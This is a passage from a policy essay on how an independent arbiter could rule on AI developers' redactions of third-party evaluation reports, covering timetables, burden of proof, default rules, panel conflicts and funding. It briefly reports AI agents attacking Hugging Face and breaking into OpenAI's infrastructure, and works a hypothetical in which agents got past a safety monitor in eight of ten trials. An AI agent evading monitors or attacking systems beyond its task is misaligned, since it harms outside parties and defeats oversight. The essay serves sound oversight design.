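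They sent the company a draft in July and revised it in August after receiving comments. On September 1 the company began arbitration to block publication. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the paper anyway on November 1.

The main disagreement concerned 250 patients who had given blood samples more often than the others. The company wanted the paper to include its own analysis, in which HIV levels fell more steeply in patients who received Remune. The researchers had analysed the same patients by the method in the protocol and found no significant difference. They objected that the company had picked out particular time points after the fact. Dennis Carlo, the company's president, told Times Higher Education that the company had tried to work with Kahn on an accurate and balanced manuscript (*Drug giants call the tune*, 2001).

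The contract does not seem to be public, and the two sides described it differently. It provided for arbitration, according to *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001), a note by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. Attkisson reports in *The Controversy Over Remune* that the company said Kahn needed its approval to publish and had broken a confidentiality agreement. The university argued that the agreements gave it the right to publish. Wiggin and Dana appears to side with the company on this point, writing that the paper came out "despite an agreement to the contrary".

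BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* reports that the company also argued that all the trial's investigators should have reviewed the manuscript first. UCSF replied that the researchers had repeatedly asked for the investigators' addresses and that the company had refused to provide them.

The company demanded $7 million to $10 million from Kahn and the university for the financial damage it expected from publication. It also wanted the arbitrators to stop Kahn from using the data in future. The university filed a counterclaim to establish its right to publish and to obtain the final data, as UCSF (2000) had announced when the paper came out. The company's shares fell 23% on the day of publication.

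In September 2001 the company withdrew its demand for money, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response drops UCSF suit* (2001). The philosopher Susan Haack notes in *Scientific secrecy and 'spin'* (2005) that the proceedings were private, so outsiders know almost nothing beyond the headlines about how the company ended up with no money. The case left no public reasoning to help later researchers or sponsors interpret similar contracts.

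Arbitration was also too slow to affect what readers saw. The paper came out two months after the company filed its claim, and the dispute over money lasted most of another year. Kahn could publish because the university supported him. In the 1990s, another researcher at the same university, Betty Dong, had a contract that required the drug company Boots's approval before she could publish. The university urged her to comply or else fight Boots without the university's support. She withdrew her paper on thyroid drugs, and Boots agreed to its publication only after pressure from the US drug regulator. Small AI evaluators may have nobody to support them against a claim for millions of dollars, so they would need a ruling before publication more than Kahn did.

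The company wanted the paper to include more of the data, analysed the way the company preferred. This was a disagreement about statistics and had little to do with secrecy, but the company relied on confidentiality terms to press it. An AI developer could use a broad right to redact in the same way.

### What makes review of secrecy claims workable

Requiring companies to justify each cut in writing would expose this tactic fairly quickly. If Immune Response had needed to explain what a competitor would learn from each sentence of Kahn's paper, it would have had little to say about most of them. EMA's table also puts the burden of proof on the company, so the agency can reject a redaction because the argument for it is weak, without proving that publication would be harmless. When an AI evaluator objects to a cut today, the company does not bear that burden.

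The definition of a secret also has to be narrow. METR's contract for the November assessment let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information, but being nonpublic is only the first half of EMA's test. EMA also asks whether disclosure may undermine a legitimate economic interest, and it can reject a claim because the information contains nothing innovative or because the public interest favours disclosure. "Legitimate economic interest" is still a broad phrase, and it could cover sales a developer would lose over a bad safety finding. EMA keeps the exception small largely by presuming that trial results are public. An arbiter for AI could likewise presume that safety findings are public.

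As on the classification panel, someone other than the secret's owner must make the decision. Companies made many secrecy claims for information that was already public, which suggests that they are poor judges of their own secrets, whether through carelessness or self-interest. EPA reduces the work of outside review by sampling claims, although the claims it does not select can stand unexamined. For a report with a few dozen redactions, an arbiter would probably have time to examine every one that the evaluator disputed.

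Both regulators have powers that an arbiter for AI may lack. Drug companies need EMA's assessment to sell a new medicine throughout the EU, and US law requires chemical companies to give EPA information. Each regulator also holds the full documents before a dispute begins and can publish a passage after ruling against the company, unless a court stops it. An AI developer that disliked an arbiter's first few rulings might stop inviting evaluators.

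## How an arbiter would take and decide a case

A developer is more likely to accept a ruling it dislikes if it agreed to the procedure before anyone knew what the evaluator would find. Nobody seems to have run such a procedure for an AI evaluation, but most of its steps have at least partial precedent. In this illustrative timetable, day 0 is when the evaluator sends the developer a draft report.

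| Step | Deadline | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree terms and name an arbiter | Before testing | Contracts for cybersecurity tests; arbitration clauses in research contracts |
| The developer lists its objections, passage by passage | Day 10 | The justification table that drug companies send to the European Medicines Agency |
| Both sides look for substitute wording | Day 15 | The August investigation at OpenAI; the EU's Digital Services Act |
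| Unsettled passages go to the arbiter automatically | Day 15 | None; this step is new |
| The arbiter reads the draft in a secure room | Day 20 | Partial: outsiders have read unredacted reports from Anthropic, but could not rule on the cuts |
| Each side makes one written submission | Day 20 | Partial: ordinary arbitration, with added protection for secrets |
| The arbiter rules on each passage | Day 30 | Partial: the US classification panel can release part of a document, but does not choose between rival wordings |
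| The evaluator publishes the report and a record of the rulings | Day 32 | Partial: METR's redaction statements; EPA's published rulings on chemical companies' secrecy claims |

### Terms agreed before testing

Charnock and colleagues point to cybersecurity, where a tester and the company it will test agree on rules of engagement in advance. They recommend similar agreements for embedded assessments, covering access, security, independence and legal protection. The same agreement could also cover disputes over publication. It would list the permitted grounds for redaction, name the arbiter and set the deadlines. It would also include a default rule on whether the evaluator may publish a disputed passage if no ruling arrives in time. The developer would consent in advance to the publication of anything the arbiter restores.

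Fair rules are easier to agree on before testing starts, because neither side knows yet which findings will embarrass the developer. The two sides could even agree then that the exact size of a training run always stays confidential, and that the evaluator may always publish how often a safety monitor fails. They can't foresee every finding, so they would also need some general grounds for withholding information. But the developer should not be able to add a new ground after reading the draft.

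An arbiter who rules on redactions could not stop a developer from excluding a subject from the evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. METR disclosed these limits, so readers at least know what it did not examine. If the evaluator also published the pre-test plan that Kalkar and colleagues propose, readers could see whether the developer had narrowed the scope after the work began.

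### Itemised objections and the burden of proof

The developer would have ten days to list the passages it wants to cut. For each one, it would name a ground from the agreed list and explain what a competitor or an attacker could do with the information, since calling a passage "confidential" would not be enough. It would also confirm that the information is not already public, say how long it needs protection, and suggest other wording.

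A developer could not have a passage redacted on the ground that it is wrong. The evaluator would correct any real error and otherwise print the developer's reply beside the passage.

The developer would have to prove that each redaction is necessary. If the evaluator instead had to prove that the public needs each passage, it could lose most of its evidence in a series of individually reasonable rulings, because readers can usually manage without any single figure. The developer also knows far more about what its information is worth. Putting the burden on the developer fits *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), which advises evaluators to maximise transparency by default.

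ISED also advises evaluators to leave out of public reports anything that could help people misuse a model. This seems right, and it suggests a lower standard of proof for security claims. A developer claiming a trade secret would have to show that a competitor would probably learn something useful. For a security claim, it would only have to describe a realistic way for an attacker to use the passage, because wrongly releasing it could hurt people outside the dispute. Developers might respond by relabeling trade secrets as security problems. To discourage this, the arbiter could require every security claim to include a date by which the developer expects to fix the weakness. A training method would then be hard to present as a security problem, because it has nothing to fix.

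Evaluators sometimes want to withhold material themselves. If they publish their test questions, for example, future models may be trained on them, and the test would no longer be a valid measure. ISED suggests keeping a large share of these questions private. The arbiter would have no role here unless the developer objected to releasing the rest.

### Looking for substitute wording

The two sides would then have five days to settle as many objections as they can. The inquiry at OpenAI shows several ways to do this. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty on intellectual property grounds, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. METR also replaced a sensitive part of one agent's name with a neutral word and explained the change in a footnote. Another part of the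 report includes a note that OpenAI removed some context about how a model was trained and used.

These changes preserve much of the meaning, and readers can see where they occur. But a paraphrase makes readers depend on the evaluator's interpretation, so METR marked the parts of an excerpt that it was unsure how to interpret.

In negotiation, an evaluator who is short of time may accept wording that contains almost no information. The public record should therefore show how many passages the two sides settled between themselves and how they settled them.

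### Who may refer a dispute

Whoever has to start the arbitration bears most of the effort and awkwardness. If only the evaluator can refer a dispute, every cut it doesn't contest will stand, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may contest very few. If the developer has to refer the dispute, the evaluator only needs to refuse the cut, but a developer with a large legal department could refer every refusal.

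Automatic referral would avoid much of this. Any passage still in dispute on day 15 would go to the arbiter without either side filing a complaint. The evaluator could end the dispute by accepting the cut, and the developer could end it by withdrawing the objection.

Outsiders could have a smaller role later. A researcher who reads the published report might ask the arbiter a year later whether a redaction is still necessary. This would help with secrets that lose their value quickly, but would add to the arbiter's workload.

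### What the arbiter reads

The arbiter should read the whole draft, but receive the underlying evidence only when a ruling depends on it. If it saw only the parts relevant to its case, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, it could not tell whether readers could work out a redacted figure from numbers elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic has already shown outsiders material of this kind. In 2025, it gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage risk. METR also received an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026).

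An arbiter's instructions would need to explicitly include judging whether withholding evidence is appropriate, because a reviewer can have access to the evidence without being asked to assess that decision. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR said that the report relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, some of which METR had seen. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

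The arbiter could read the draft in the developer's offices, on a computer the developer manages. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for evaluators. They also warn that a court may be able to compel disclosure of documents once a developer has shared them. An arbiter who takes no copies has less to hand over. The developer should not read the arbiter's notes, because they would reveal how the arbiter is leaning, but it also won't want them to leave the building. A third party could hold them in escrow.

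### Submissions and the ruling

Each side would have until day 20 to submit one written statement. The developer would explain the harm it expects, and the evaluator would explain why readers need the passage and whether any conclusion depends on it.

If a developer cannot explain why a detail is valuable without revealing another secret, it could put that part of its argument in a closed annex that only the arbiter reads, as long as the evaluator gets a summary it can answer. This should rarely be necessary, because embedded evaluators have often seen much of the material already. The arbiter should also search public sources for the disputed information, because companies often claim secrecy for facts that are already public.

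An arbiter that could only accept or reject redactions would be simple to run, but it would handle some passages badly, such as a paragraph with one dangerous detail and four sentences that the public should read. An arbiter with the power to rewrite could remove the detail and keep the rest, but it would become a second editor, and the evaluator might have to publish sentences it does not believe.

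Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, is a possible compromise. Each side would submit the wording it prefers, and the arbiter would choose one version without changing it. A developer that proposed uselessly vague wording would probably lose, and so would an evaluator that insisted on a dangerous detail. The arbiter could still uphold the entire cut if neither version was safe, or restore the original text if the developer had not proved its case. An evaluator that thought the chosen wording was misleading could print a marked gap instead.

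The arbiter should never withhold a finding because it makes the developer look bad. For example, Charnock and colleagues say a developer might press the evaluator to omit a near miss that revealed an important weakness but caused no harm. Under these rules, the arbiter would decide against the developer.

Some unfavourable findings are also dangerous to publish. Usually the arbiter could keep the technical detail out and let the evaluator report the problem, its severity and how long the developer had known about it. Occasionally even this would help an attacker find the weakness. The arbiter could then delay publication for perhaps 30 days at a time while the developer fixed the weakness, but could not suppress the finding permanently.

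### The public record

The evaluator would mark every cut in the published report, which is stricter than METR's practice in its Frontier Risk Report. Beside each mark, it would give the reason for the cut, when the cut expires, and whether the two sides agreed to it or the arbiter imposed it.

The arbiter would publish a short reason for each ruling. For example, it might write that it upheld the removal of a figure because a competitor could use it to estimate the cost of a training method, and that no conclusion in the report depended on the figure. When a reason would itself reveal the secret, the arbiter would publish only the ground and the outcome, and keep the full reason in a confidential file for later panels to consult.

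### A hypothetical report with 30 requested redactions

Suppose an evaluator has spent three months studying how a developer monitors its AI agents. The developer reads the draft and asks for 30 redactions. In the next five days the two sides settle 18 of them. The evaluator accepts six cuts, they agree on new wording for nine passages, and the developer withdraws three objections after finding the information on its own website. The other 12 passages go to the arbiter:

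| Ruling | Passages | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 4 | The exact compute used in two training runs, a supplier's confidential price, and a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed |
| Reworded | 5 | The monitor's failure in one test, two descriptions of internal tools, and two quotations that would identify members of staff |
| Rejected | 3 | A near miss, a headcount figure that an executive had given in an interview, and a finding that nobody read the monitor's alerts at weekends |

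The dispute over the monitor's failure shows how rewording could work. The letters in the original stand for technical details that a real report would spell out:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Agents using technique A got past the monitor in eight trials out of ten, because component B does not record that type of action. Staff reported the gap in March, and it was still open in June. |
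| Developer's proposal | The evaluation identified opportunities to improve the monitor's coverage. |
| Evaluator's proposal | Agents using one technique got past the monitor in eight trials out of ten. Staff reported the gap in March, and it was still open in June. |

The arbiter chooses the evaluator's version because it leaves out the technique and the component, which an attacker would need to know. Readers mainly need to know how often the monitor failed and how long the developer left the gap open, and the developer's version would have hidden both.

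The exact figure is also more useful than "most trials" because it lets readers see how thin the evidence is. ISED recommends that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, which show how far a result might change if someone repeated the test with similar questions. For eight failures in ten trials, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%.

The final version omits ten of the 30 passages, rewords 14, and keeps six as the evaluator wrote them. The arbiter sided fully with the developer in only four of its 12 rulings. The two sides had already settled the easier requests, so these rulings don't show that two-thirds of all the developer's requests were excessive.

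### What happens if no ruling arrives in time

If the disputed passage stays secret until the arbiter rules, the developer gains from every delay. It could answer the arbiter's questions late or send hundreds of pages of technical background. If the passage is released when the arbiter misses a deadline, the evaluator gains from delay instead, and a backlog at the arbiter's office could expose a trade secret or a working attack before anyone had reviewed it.

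Suppose the arbiter had missed its deadline on all 12 passages in the hypothetical case. Releasing the originals would have published details that the arbiter would have kept out in nine cases, the four upheld and the five reworded. Withholding everything would have kept back text that the arbiter would have let readers see in eight cases, the five reworded and the three rejected. Neither rule does well, and a wrongful release, unlike most wrongful cuts, is permanent.

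Publishing the evaluator's alternative wording would often be better than either. In the monitor case, it would have produced the same text as the ruling. The developer would also gain less from delay, because readers would get the main point on time. The evaluator would have to submit the wording by day 15, and the arbiter would need to check quickly that it contained nothing plainly dangerous.

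The default could also depend on the type of claim and on who caused the delay:

| Developer's claim | If the developer misses a deadline | If the arbiter misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The passage is wrong or unfair | Publish the original | Publish the original with the developer's reply |
| It reveals a trade secret | Publish the original | Publish the evaluator's alternative; the original waits for a ruling |
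| It would help an attacker | Publish only the general finding | Publish only the general finding; the detail waits for a ruling, or for a fix if that comes first |
| It contains another person's or company's confidential information | Withhold that information | Withhold that information |

A developer that missed a deadline would therefore lose its own trade secrets, but it would not put outsiders at risk or expose a customer's data. If the evaluator missed a deadline, the developer's proposed wording would stand.

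Developers may find the second row hard to accept, since they could lose a valuable secret over one late email. A short grace period, with a warning to a senior executive, would deal with honest mistakes. The rule about the arbiter's own delays is more generous to developers. It withholds the original trade secret until the arbiter decides, so they would still benefit from a slow panel.

Even a month is too long to wait when a finding concerns an ongoing danger. An evaluator could ask for an urgent ruling if waiting would expose people outside the company to serious harm and publication would help them protect themselves. One member of the panel would decide within 48 hours whether the evaluator could publish a short, general statement. The details would go through the ordinary procedure.

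Many urgent problems would not need this route, because the developer can fix them sooner. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug, found by METR, that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored.

Other dangers develop too quickly for even a 48-hour ruling. According to METR, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on July 11, and the activity wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12. An evaluator who had seen this should have been free to warn Hugging Face at once. The terms could let evaluators privately warn anyone in immediate danger without permission from the developer or the arbiter. Such a warning need not reveal how the developer's models work.

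### How many disputes a panel could handle

Suppose five developers each host one team of evaluators. Each team publishes a report every quarter, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, and 12 disputed passages from each report go to the same arbiter. That makes 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 disputes a year. A panel that decides 15 a month would decide 180 a year, so the backlog would grow by 60 a year. After two years, 120 disputes would be waiting, which is eight months' work.

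By then, a new dispute would wait about eight months for a ruling due in 15 days, so the default rule would determine the outcome of almost every case. Even a fair panel could have little effect on what readers saw.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Disputes a year | Rulings a year | Queue after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 240 | 180 | 120 |
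| Nine referrals per report instead of 12 | 180 | 180 | None |
| 20 rulings a month instead of 15 | 240 | 240 | None |
| Two teams of evaluators at each developer | 480 | 180 | 600 |

The easiest improvement is to settle three more passages per report before referral. The last row describes a realistic danger, since OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November alone. At 15 rulings a month, a queue of 600 would take more than three years to clear.

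Annual totals also don't show when disputes would arrive. Charnock and colleagues note that a quarterly schedule matches the default in California's SB 53 for reporting assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of AI. If all five teams follow that schedule and publish at the end of the quarter, 60 disputes will arrive together. A panel deciding 20 a month would take three months to finish them, just as the next 60 came in. To decide them all within 15 days, it would need a rate of 120 a month.

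If the reports were spread evenly over the year, 12 disputes would arrive about every 18 days. The panel could then meet its deadline by deciding 24 a month. It could save more time by deciding similar objections together, such as five to the same compute figure.

### Signs that the procedure is failing

A developer might object to 200 passages and give nearly the same reason for each. If the two sides settled the same share as before, 80 disputes from a single report would reach the arbiter, more than five months' work at 15 a month. The arbiter could refuse any objection that doesn't give a reason specific to its passage. It could also make the developer rank its objections, then hear only the first 15 or so, plus any others that raise a real security risk. Publishing the number of objections per report for each developer would show whether any developer was filing large numbers of them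 as a tactic.

Knowing who asked for extensions is more informative than knowing how many there were. A complicated report may justify one extension, but the arbiter should start refusing if the same developer asks for more time whenever a report is unfavourable. The arbiter should also publish its own delays, since a panel that is always late may have too few members.

Unexplained rulings are harder to detect, because a panel can publish a reason every time without explaining anything. EPA did this when it used the same sentence for hundreds of approvals. One test would be to give experienced evaluators the facts of a few old cases and the arbiter's earlier reasons, and ask them to predict the outcomes. If they did no better than chance, the published reasons would be little help to anyone drafting the next report.

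The most serious failure would be evaluators leaving out anything the developer might contest because they find arbitration tiring or risky. Referrals would then fall, which could be mistaken for success. Similar pressures already exist without an arbiter. To its credit, METR acknowledged in its report on the Hugging Face incident that it relies on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting researchers in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Other evaluators may feel the same pressure without disclosing it.

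The arbiter could check for self-censorship by occasionally comparing the private report an evaluator gives the developer with the first draft of the public report. Many differences would be innocent, because a private report should contain details the public does not need. But if several evaluators repeatedly left serious weaknesses they had reported privately out of their public drafts, the arbiter would have reason to ask them why, in confidence and without the developer present.

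## Who would serve as arbiters

An arbiter for AI evaluation would have to know enough about the most capable models to judge what a passage would reveal, and have no stake in whether it is published. People with this knowledge often have a stake, because many of them gained it working for a developer or an evaluator.

### Matching expertise to the objection

To judge whether a passage would help an attacker, a panel needs someone who has broken into or defended computer systems. Banks, governments and security firms employ many such people, so finding one without ties to an AI developer should be fairly easy. The panel would need a different specialist for a passage about dangerous biology, and could call one in when such a case arose.

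A trade-secret claim raises both a legal and a technical question. A lawyer or retired judge who has handled such cases knows what a company must show and can recognise a claim that is too vague, but probably can't tell whether rival engineers have already worked out a training method. Someone who recently left a rival might know, but would still owe that company confidentiality. A ruling that "competitors already use this" could then reveal the rival's secret.

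The panel also needs an expert in model evaluation, even though it would not rule on whether a finding is correct. The expert would have to notice when new wording changes a finding's meaning or when a conclusion depends on a figure that the developer wants to cut.

One person is unlikely to have all these skills. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI assurance, the wider practice of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. Between November 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 15 people, including auditors, model evaluators and experts from standards and training bodies. The interviewees generally thought the work required technical, legal and risk-management skills, and preferred a team of specialists to one generalist. Groves and colleagues add that such a team works only if its members can explain their fields to each other. On an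 arbitration panel, for example, a lawyer would need to understand an engineer's reasoning well enough to disagree with it.

### Three forms of panel

| | Standing panel | Roster | One adjudicator with advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The same three to five people hear every case | An administrator draws three people for each case from a list of perhaps 20 | One person, such as a retired judge, decides after hearing technical advisers |
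| Main strength | Consistent rulings | Several panels can sit at once, and anyone with a conflict is easy to replace | Only one person has to be fully neutral |
| Main weakness | A few people learn every developer's secrets, and a conflict leaves an empty seat | Panels may treat similar claims differently | The adjudicator may simply adopt an adviser's opinion |

If 60 disputes arrive together at the end of a quarter, a single standing panel has to decide them all. Five panels drawn from a roster would have 12 each, but they might disagree about what counts as a trade secret. A sensible compromise would be to have two or three permanent legal members chair the panels and draw the technical members from a roster.

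With a single adjudicator, the advisers could have minor conflicts of interest as long as they disclosed them, because they would not vote. But an adjudicator who cannot follow a technical argument has to trust whoever explains it. Asking two advisers to answer separately in writing would at least show when they disagree.

### Evidence on the shortage of neutral experts

Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contracted evaluators. They cite *Going pro?* by Groves and colleagues, but its interviews were about how to turn AI assurance into a profession, and the study did not set out to count evaluators or trace their careers. *Going pro?* also mentions an estimate that more than 500 companies offer AI assurance in the UK, about 80 of them specialists, which doesn't suggest a shortage.

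However, much of that experience may not carry over to reports on frontier models. One interviewee described the evaluation practices for AI agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who audits hiring software may be little help in deciding what a rival would learn from a description of an agent monitor.

The evidence on social ties comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 policy piece by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva. Kalkar and colleagues quote it as finding "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees, who often share networks and ideas about AI risk. It also warns of an ideological "monoculture". The quoted passages are general observations and are not based on a survey or count. Bogen also co-wrote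 *Going pro?*, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives examples of connections involving the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These examples show that the field is closely connected, but not that the connections changed any finding. Some organisations depend on developers less than others. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research writes that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

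### Conflict rules and what they cost

Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. An arbiter should extend this rule to shares in any competing developer, because a shareholder in OpenAI could profit from a ruling that released Anthropic's training methods. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees usually cannot sell their shares until after a certain period, so the extended rule would exclude some of them for years.

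Bak-Coleman criticises the Forum's standard, AEF-1, for overlooking recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and for being lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his satirical example, a company's co-founder gives his shares to his sister and then sets up the organisation that evaluates the company. An arbiter's declaration of interests should cover at least the previous two years and explicitly include siblings and partners. Kalkar and colleagues want to stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, and the same ban would suit arbiters.

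Future jobs are harder to control. A New York bill would let a state office bar the employees of accredited verifiers from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators as a way to protect intellectual property. An arbiter would need a cooling-off period because the hope of a job could influence a ruling and because the new employer could benefit from what the arbiter had read.

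Each rule is reasonable, but together they could exclude almost everyone. Suppose 60 people have the scarcest skill, recent experience of training or testing the most capable models. The numbers here are invented, and each row counts only people whom the earlier rules had not already excluded:

| Rule | People excluded | People left |
|---|---|---|
| No current job at a developer | 30 | 30 |
| No shares in any developer | 8 | 22 |
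| No job or consulting work for a developer in the past two years | 5 | 17 |
| No current job at an evaluator | 8 | 9 |

If a two-year ban on joining a developer after serving put off five of the nine candidates, four would remain. That would be one too few if five reports arrived together, because each report's panel would need one of them.

The rule on evaluators' employees is the easiest to relax. If they stepped aside only from cases involving their own employer or a closely linked organisation, most of the eight could return. The cooling-off period could also be shortened to six months and cover only the developers whose drafts the arbiter had read. This would restrict members much less, but it would also protect less well against an informal promise of a job. Members should still be barred from owning shares in developers or working for them, because either gives a member a direct financial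 interest in the result.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors who work with a single AI company, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. An arbiter who heard the same developer's disputes every quarter might likewise come to accept its view of what is secret. But if no arbiter could hear the same developer twice, its four reports a year would use up all nine experts in just over two years. Requiring a one-year gap would be more practical.

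### Evaluators' interests and views about AI risk

OpenSAFELY uses researchers to check other researchers' results, but its checkers do not settle disputes between researchers and a company. An arbiter who works for an evaluator has an interest in rulings that let evaluators publish more, since those rulings may apply to her employer's next report. So at most one member of a panel should come from an evaluator, and nobody should hear a case brought by an organisation that shares a board member or major funder with their own. Funders can also have interests in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not require evaluators' donors to disclose theirs.

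Many evaluators also hold strong views about AI. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from the AI safety community, describes evaluation as a go-to project for people who want to prevent human extinction, and names Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as the most notable examples. In *The Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs write that NGOs and "nascent political movements" increasingly advance the field.

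It is hard to predict from an arbiter's views on AI risk which side they would favour in a dispute over redaction. An arbiter who fears a catastrophe might want the public to see all the evidence, or might agree with Anthropic that some details could speed up its competitors. One who thinks the danger is exaggerated might not see why readers need the evidence. A rule excluding everyone with strong views would therefore remove many qualified people without clearly making the panel fairer.

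Kalkar and colleagues say neutral evaluators can have views about AI as long as those views don't determine the findings in advance. They leave open how to detect ideological conflicts, but one of their ideas for testing evaluators' skill, hiding simulated cases among routine work, might help. An administrator could give an arbiter an invented passage about a monitor that fails eight tests out of ten, and months later a similar passage about one that passes eight. If the arbiter regularly cut the figure from only one version, something other than concern for secrecy would seem to be influencing the decisions.

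### Appointing and removing members

In commercial arbitration, each side often names one panel member, and those two choose a chair. This gives both sides some reason to trust the panel, but the two members may act as advocates for the sides that named them and leave the chair to decide alone. A developer that arbitrates every quarter would also learn which candidates favour secrecy, while a small evaluator with one report a year would not.

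Government appointment would give arbiters more public authority and less reason to please either side. According to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the European Commission has appointed independent experts to a scientific panel under the EU's AI Act. The US classification panel consists entirely of government officials. But governments buy AI models and may have their own reasons to keep a finding quiet. A new administration could also replace the arbiters. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts.

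An independent committee seems the most promising option. Kalkar and colleagues propose a committee for assigning evaluators to companies, whose members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Developers and evaluators could both have the same limited right to object to arbiters.

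Someone would still have to appoint the committee, and organisations in the field might favour themselves. When Groves and colleagues asked who should set standards or certify professionals, many interviewees suggested their own organisations. Nominations from bodies outside the field, such as a scientific academy and a bar association, would reduce this problem, although those bodies might find it harder to recognise a good candidate.

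Members also need protection from removal after an unpopular ruling. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals over content on its platforms, provides a partial model. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must approve any termination. An arbiter's contract could allow removal only for leaking, hiding a conflict of interest or repeatedly missing deadlines. A single term of perhaps three years, with no reappointment, would give members less reason to please whoever appointed them, but it would use up scarce experts faster.

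### The arbiter as a leak risk

A draft report contains much less than the embedded team has already seen, so letting three more people read it adds only modestly to the risk of a leak. But an arbiter who heard cases from all five developers would learn secrets from each of them. Limiting each arbiter to one or two developers would reduce this exposure but require a larger roster.

Arbiters should pass a background check before they read anything. If the developer ran the check, it could reject a strict arbiter by calling them a security risk. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body or a trusted third party vet evaluators, and the same arrangement would suit arbiters.

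Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising embedded evaluators, physically separating them from unrelated work and limiting what leaves the site. An arbiter could similarly read the draft on an offline computer, in a room where phones are not allowed, and take notes only in a numbered notebook that stays there. The computer would log which pages each person opened. If a secret later appeared in the press, investigators could use the log to narrow down who leaked it and help clear anyone who had never opened the page.

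The log, like the arbiter's notes, could reveal how the arbiter is leaning, so the third party that holds the notes should also hold the log and release the relevant entries only after a suspected leak. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators who mishandle proprietary information to lose their certification and face legal consequences. Arbiters could accept similar penalties for leaks, provided that a ruling to release a passage never counted as a leak.

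### Who controls the reading room

A developer that runs the reading room could interfere with the arbiter's work by issuing passes slowly, watching the screens, or closing the room for maintenance the day before a ruling. Adan and colleagues count evaluators as controlling their own infrastructure only if a provider cannot withdraw it at will. An ordinary room in a developer's offices would not meet that condition.

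A company that owns the testing equipment does not always control the test, however. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists among the Forum's founding members. The test ran inside Google's secure computing system. Both sides approved the code, and hardware checks verified it, before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model weights were loaded. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its results, so Google provided the system without seeing the questions. But the technology gave AVERI no power to publish. AVERI's report to Google was confidential, and no safety score for Gemini became public.

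Arbiters have to read the disputed text themselves, so encryption cannot replace the reading room. The draft could go to a neutral site, such as a law firm's office, because a 50-page report is easy to move and guard. Large sets of agent logs might have to stay with the developer. The contract should then count any day the developer closes the room or refuses a pass as the developer's delay. Under the default rule, the developer could lose its trade-secret claims because of such delays, so it would have a strong reason to keep the room open.

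## Who would pay for the arbiter

An arbiter that hears hundreds of disputes a year would need full-time staff, secure rooms and experts who could earn a great deal elsewhere. AI developers can easily afford this, but they have an interest in the rulings. So do evaluators, most of whom have far less money. Governments and charities could pay instead, but either might stop when its priorities change.

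### When the judged company pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled mortgages into a security would pay a credit rating agency to grade its risk for investors. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another that would give it. A strict agency therefore lost the fee, and probably the bank's next few deals. Grades could rise without bribery because lenient agencies won more business. Investors relied on AAA grades for securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities then collapsed in value along with the housing market.

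Depending on a single large client can have a similar effect. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. The firm overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

An arbiter would be in a somewhat better position than a rating agency. If the contract names the arbiter before testing starts, a developer that loses a ruling can't take the same passage to another arbiter. The evaluator also takes part in the case and would notice if the arbiter kept favouring the developer, whereas investors had no part in the rating. But the developer could still name a more lenient arbiter in its next contract, and an arbiter with only five developers as clients could hardly ignore the risk of losing one.

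### Five existing ways to pay an outside body

Kalkar and colleagues suggest five bodies as models for funding AI evaluation. They differ most in who can reduce the money:

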